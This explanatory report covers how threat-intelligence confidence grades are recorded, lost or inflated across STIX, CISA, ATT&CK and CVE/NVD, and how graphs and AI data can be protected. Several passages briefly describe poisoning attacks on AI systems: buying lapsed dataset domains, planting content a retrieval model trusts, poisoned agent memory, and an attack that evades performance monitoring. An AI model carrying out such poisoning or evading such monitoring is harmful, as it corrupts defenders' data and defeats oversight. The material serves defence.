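Many analysts use the Admiralty code, which began in military intelligence. They give the source a letter, from A for "completely reliable" to E for "unreliable", and the claim a number, from 1 for "confirmed by other sources" to 5 for "improbable". F means that the analyst can't judge the source, and 6 that they can't judge the claim.

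The grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular claim is true. If someone breaks into a respected security company's blog and posts a false report, the company may still deserve an A, but an analyst can give the claim a 5 if it contradicts everything else she knows. The threat intelligence platform OpenCTI also separates the two. According to its *Reliability and Confidence*, reliability depends on a source's technical abilities or its history, and organisations often set it centrally because few individual analysts know the whole history.

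Corroboration improves a claim's grade only if the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent report raises it to 94%. If the second report only copies the first, the probability stays at 80%.

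### One report on its way into a graph

In an invented example, an analyst reads a small security company's report that malware called Greyfinch contacts a server at a certain internet address. The company has usually been right, and the claim fits what she knows, but nobody else has confirmed it. She grades the report C2, where C means the source is fairly reliable and 2 means the claim is probably true.

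She shares the report in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format for exchanging threat intelligence. STIX stores intelligence as linked objects, so it converts easily into a knowledge graph. The specification from the standards body OASIS (2025) includes an optional confidence value from 0 to 100 and a table for converting other scales, in which "probably true" becomes 70. The table has no entry for the source's letter, so the C is lost. dogesec, which produces intelligence in STIX, found no simple, standard way to include the full code.

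The people who drafted STIX discussed this problem in 2016. One of them, Dave Cridland, objected that a single confidence score couldn't represent an Admiralty code. Keirstead (2016), an IBM engineer, replied that credibility and relevance would probably need their own measures, but that the group had to tackle one at a time.

A partner organisation then imports the file into a platform from the company EclecticIQ. The company's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* explains that the platform converts the number to a word, such as "Medium" or "High", and converts the word back to a number on export. The 70 becomes "High" and is exported as 85. In OASIS's table, any value from 80 to 100 means "confirmed by other sources", so the exported file marks the claim as confirmed even though no other source has confirmed it.

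| Analyst's grade for the claim | STIX value | Value after import and export | What the new value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, improbable | 10 | 15 | Improbable |
| 4, doubtful | 30 | 50 | Possibly true |
| 3, possibly true | 50 | 50 | Possibly true |
| 2, probably true | 70 | 85 | Confirmed by other sources |
| 1, confirmed by other sources | 90 | 85 | Confirmed by other sources |

Two of the five grades rise and none falls. The platform follows OASIS's own tables, so this isn't a programming error. The platform keeps the original number in a stored copy of the imported object, but doesn't use or export it.

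The claim finally becomes the fact "Greyfinch, communicates with, this address". A STIX link can have its own confidence value, but the object for an address or a file has no field for either a confidence value or an author. The graph therefore keeps the confidence value of 85 only if its builder copies it to the link. If software extracts the fact from the report's text instead, the fact probably has no grade, like many of the links in medical graphs.

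A blank confidence value is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that an analyst graded the claim 6 ("truth cannot be judged") or that nobody graded it.

### Old and withdrawn indicators

An indicator is a pattern, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that helps defenders detect malicious activity. When attackers move to a new server, an innocent customer may get the old address. If 10% of the addresses attackers still held passed to other users each week, only 28% of the original addresses would still belong to the attackers after 12 weeks.

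STIX lets an indicator's author set an end date, but an indicator without one stays valid indefinitely. Graph builders can set their own limit. They can keep the record that Greyfinch used an address in March, which remains useful for investigating old intrusions, but they should stop the firewall from blocking that address in December.

Authors can also revoke an indicator that turns out to be wrong. OASIS leaves the handling of revoked data to each recipient's software, so a graph may keep the false fact. A company that republishes an indicator with changes has to give it a new identifier and becomes the copy's author, so revoking the original doesn't revoke the copy. The company should link the copy to the original so that other users can find the copy, but STIX doesn't require this link.

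### Automatic grading of shared indicators

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) designed an automatic way to grade indicators that organisations shared through its exchange service. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) adapts the credibility half of the Admiralty code. For an indicator that somebody has reported as malicious, the software works through four checks and stops at the first match:

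1. If the indicator is on a list of known harmless ones, it gets "improbable" (10).
2. If the organisation has observed it, or one of its sensors has detected it, it gets "confirmed" (90).
3. If an analyst has already verified it, it gets "probably true" (70).
4. If another source confirms it, it gets "possibly true" (50). Otherwise it gets "doubtfully true" (30).

The first check would stop an attacker from getting a popular payment service blocked, as long as the service is on the list. A smaller legitimate service may not be on it. If "observed" includes ordinary connections, a false warning about such a service would get the highest grade when the organisation uses it every day. The last check can't distinguish an independent source from a copy.

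CISA tells users to ignore the submitter's reputation when they apply this method. This prevents a good reputation from raising the grade of a false claim, but it also prevents users from lowering a claim's grade because its source has a long record of false reports.

### What ATT&CK's editors verify

The large public catalogues have human reviewers, but their checks differ from one catalogue to another. MITRE's *Contribute* asks for evidence that real attackers have used a technique, and MITRE rejects techniques that are hypothetical or have been shown only in a laboratory. Information about a group or its software needs at least one public reference. MITRE gives priority to common behaviour with clear public evidence and doesn't promise to accept, or even answer, every proposal.

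MITRE's staff can check whether the references support an entry and whether ATT&CK already covers the behaviour. They usually can't inspect the victims' computers, so they have to trust that a public report describes real observations. A convincing fabricated report could pass, although the slow release schedule gives other researchers time to dispute it.

Accurate reports can also give a distorted picture. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* warns that companies tend to report new techniques and neglect familiar ones, and that each company sees only some kinds of attack. A graph built from ATT&CK may therefore make a technique look rare when companies have just stopped writing about it. In February 2026, MITRE created an advisory council of outside experts and its own staff. The council's remit includes quality standards, but it can't overrule MITRE.

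### CVE and NVD records under pressure

The CVE programme is voluntary, but organisations that join as numbering authorities must follow its rules. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* (2026), took effect on 25 August and cover how to decide whether something is a vulnerability, assign it a number and resolve disputes. MITRE acts as the authority of last resort when a product's supplier has no numbering authority, or when someone has successfully disputed another authority's decision (MITRE, 2026).

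A CVE number doesn't guarantee that anyone has proved the flaw exists. At least until a revision in July 2025, the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* let an authority of last resort publish a record marked "disputed" when the evidence didn't prove the flaw. The curl developers encountered this label when they tried to get a bogus record removed.

CVE records are rarely disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 31,103 records for 2023, of which 126 (0.4%) were labelled "disputed" and 69 (0.2%) had been rejected after publication. These figures could mean that nearly all records are sound, but runZero also suggests that the process may discourage complaints. There may also be nobody to dispute a false record about an abandoned program.

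The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reports that CISA extended the contract by 11 months just before it ran out. According to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, CISA later said it would keep paying, though the programme's board hadn't seen the new contract. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill.

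The larger problem now is the volume of CVE records. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, partly because researchers use AI to find flaws. AI also produces convincing reports of flaws that may not exist, and somebody has to examine each one. In September, CISA proposed a "quality era" with more accurate records, but set no deadlines. Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't addressed the identifiers that link a flaw to the affected software. A knowledge graph needs those identifiers to connect flaws with products.

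The NVD can't make up for weak records. NIST (2026) reports enriching nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The same number would cover only about 44% of the records forecast for 2026. NIST also used to re-examine every enriched record that later changed. Since April 2026, it has done so only when it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis, or when it accepts a user's request. A graph may therefore combine a corrected CVE description with an outdated list of affected products.

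| Process | What reviewers can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Whether public evidence supports an entry | That the authors of the evidence saw a real attack |
| CVE | Whether a report meets the programme's rules | Often the finder's or supplier's account of the flaw |
| NVD | Severity and affected products, for priority records | That the flaw exists and, for many records, the supplier's severity score |

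### Guidance on protecting AI data

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint advice from US security agencies and their partners, recommends that organisations track where data came from and sign it. It also recommends using authoritative sources where possible, checking data before importing it, and recording every change in a log that allows additions but no deletions or edits.

The advice also describes a cheap attack that applies to graphs built from the web. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages. If a site's registration lapses, anyone can buy the address and replace the content. An attacker could buy enough lapsed addresses to attack some large image datasets for $60 to $1,000. The agencies recommend storing a digital fingerprint of the original page and discarding any later copy that doesn't match. This check works for an old threat report, but not for a page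 that its owner updates regularly, because legitimate changes also alter the fingerprint.

The agencies recommend accepting a claim collected from the open web only when many sites support it. An attacker then has to corrupt many sites, unless other sites copy the false claim. Like AuthRank, this rule puts the first report of a new threat at a disadvantage.

They also recommend monitoring a system's performance, because slow changes are more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data, and sudden, large changes from an attack. ROAR would probably escape this test, because it hardly affected performance on ordinary questions. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" organisations to review the advice, so none of these measures is compulsory.

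NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives defenders a common vocabulary. It includes targeted and backdoor poisoning of training data, the two aims that Xi and colleagues gave their attacker, and poisoning of the documents that a language model retrieves. It also describes possible defences, none of them mandatory, and their limits. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a voluntary guide to cybersecurity and AI, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

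MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK. Unlike ATT&CK, it includes realistic demonstrations as well as observed attacks, so it can cover knowledge poisoning before anyone confirms a real case. Its entries include planting content in the data that a retrieval system searches, and writing text that a language model mistakes for a separate retrieved document. ATLAS also lists countermeasures, but they are voluntary.

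OWASP, the software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of risks. Its 2025 list for language model applications includes poisoned training data and weaknesses in retrieval systems, and a later list for AI agents adds poisoned memory and context. OWASP recommends checking sources, controlling access to stored knowledge and recording where data came from. Its lists have no legal force, though a customer can write them into a contract. The guidance doesn't set a maximum number of false facts for a threat graph or a test that the graph must pass.

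### Testing a fact before acting on it

Security teams can also limit the harm a false fact causes after it enters the graph. Before a firewall blocks a newly reported address, software can test the blocking rule on last month's traffic. If the rule would have stopped 12,000 successful card payments, the report is probably wrong, or the address belongs to a service that many customers share. Teams can test a rule that hides alerts in the same way. If the rule would have hidden a confirmed intrusion last year, the team shouldn't use it. But a brand-new address won't appear in past records, so finding no conflict is only weak evidence that the report is true.

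A staged rollout limits the damage from errors that past data don't reveal. A company with 5,000 computers could apply a new rule to 50 of them for an hour and then check for failures. This would have helped with a fault as visible as the one in the CrowdStrike update, but it helps much less with a false fact that makes software ignore an intruder, because the 50 computers would seem to work normally.

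When the AI recommends a disruptive action, a person can approve it first. This helps only if that person checks evidence from outside the graph, such as the affected computer's logs. Requiring approval is not enough by itself, since the university analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study apparently accepted every "benign" verdict.

Teams can test all these controls by planting false reports in a separate copy of the graph. They could then measure how many the analysts catch, how long this takes, and whether staff can find every answer that a false report affected. If analysts catch 14 of 20, the catch rate is 70%, but with so few reports the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The team has to keep the test material out of shared feeds, or the exercise could poison somebody else's graph.

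### When checking takes too long

Every check gives a real intruder more time, which is a strong objection to checking every fact equally. But teams can check less before actions that they can easily undo. Acting at once makes sense when:

p × D > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the probability that the report is true, D is the damage that acting now on a true report would prevent compared with waiting, and W is the cost of acting on a false report. Suppose D is $20,000. If blocking one address for an hour has a W of $2,000, the block is worthwhile when p is above 9%. Shutting down the payment system might have a W of $100,000, so p would have to be above 83%.

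| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address for an hour | Yes, at a small cost | Automatic test on past traffic |
| Disconnect an important server | Yes, but not the lost service | Approval from someone who has seen the server's logs |
| Erase a computer | Only with a good backup | A second source and a second person |
| Close a serious alert | Not if an intruder steals data meanwhile | Evidence from the affected computer |

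Closing an alert may be the hardest decision to reverse, although it looks harmless because nothing in the network changes. An attacker who knows that short blocks need little evidence could trigger hundreds of them. A team can reduce this risk by limiting the number of automatic blocks and exempting essential services.

### How security differs from health care

Security suppliers have fewer product-safety duties than makers of medical devices. The FDA may review diagnostic software before it is used, but no regulator does the same for threat graphs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires software makers to deal with security flaws in their products, but a false statement about a hacking group isn't such a flaw. The EU AI Act's duty to resist data poisoning probably won't apply to most threat graphs either. The Act's high-risk list covers AI safety components in critical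 infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components meant only for cybersecurity.

Security analysts have a stronger habit of doubting their sources than medical reviewers do. Under the Admiralty code, they rate a source's reliability before considering its claim, whereas GRADE reviewers start from the design of the study. An invented clinical trial can therefore start with a high grade, but a threat report from an unknown author normally can't. This advantage is easy to lose in software, because STIX allows anonymous authors and has no standard place for the Admiralty reliability letter.

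Medicine has better ways than cyber defence to make somebody responsible for an error. In England, for example, clinical safety officers keep hazard logs and safety cases. A security team could keep a similar log for its graph, recording which facts can trigger an automatic action, who approved each source, and how staff would reverse a mistake. Medical publishers could adopt the security analysts' practice of grading a source separately from its claims, which would give editors a reason to look into an unknown research group before accepting its results.
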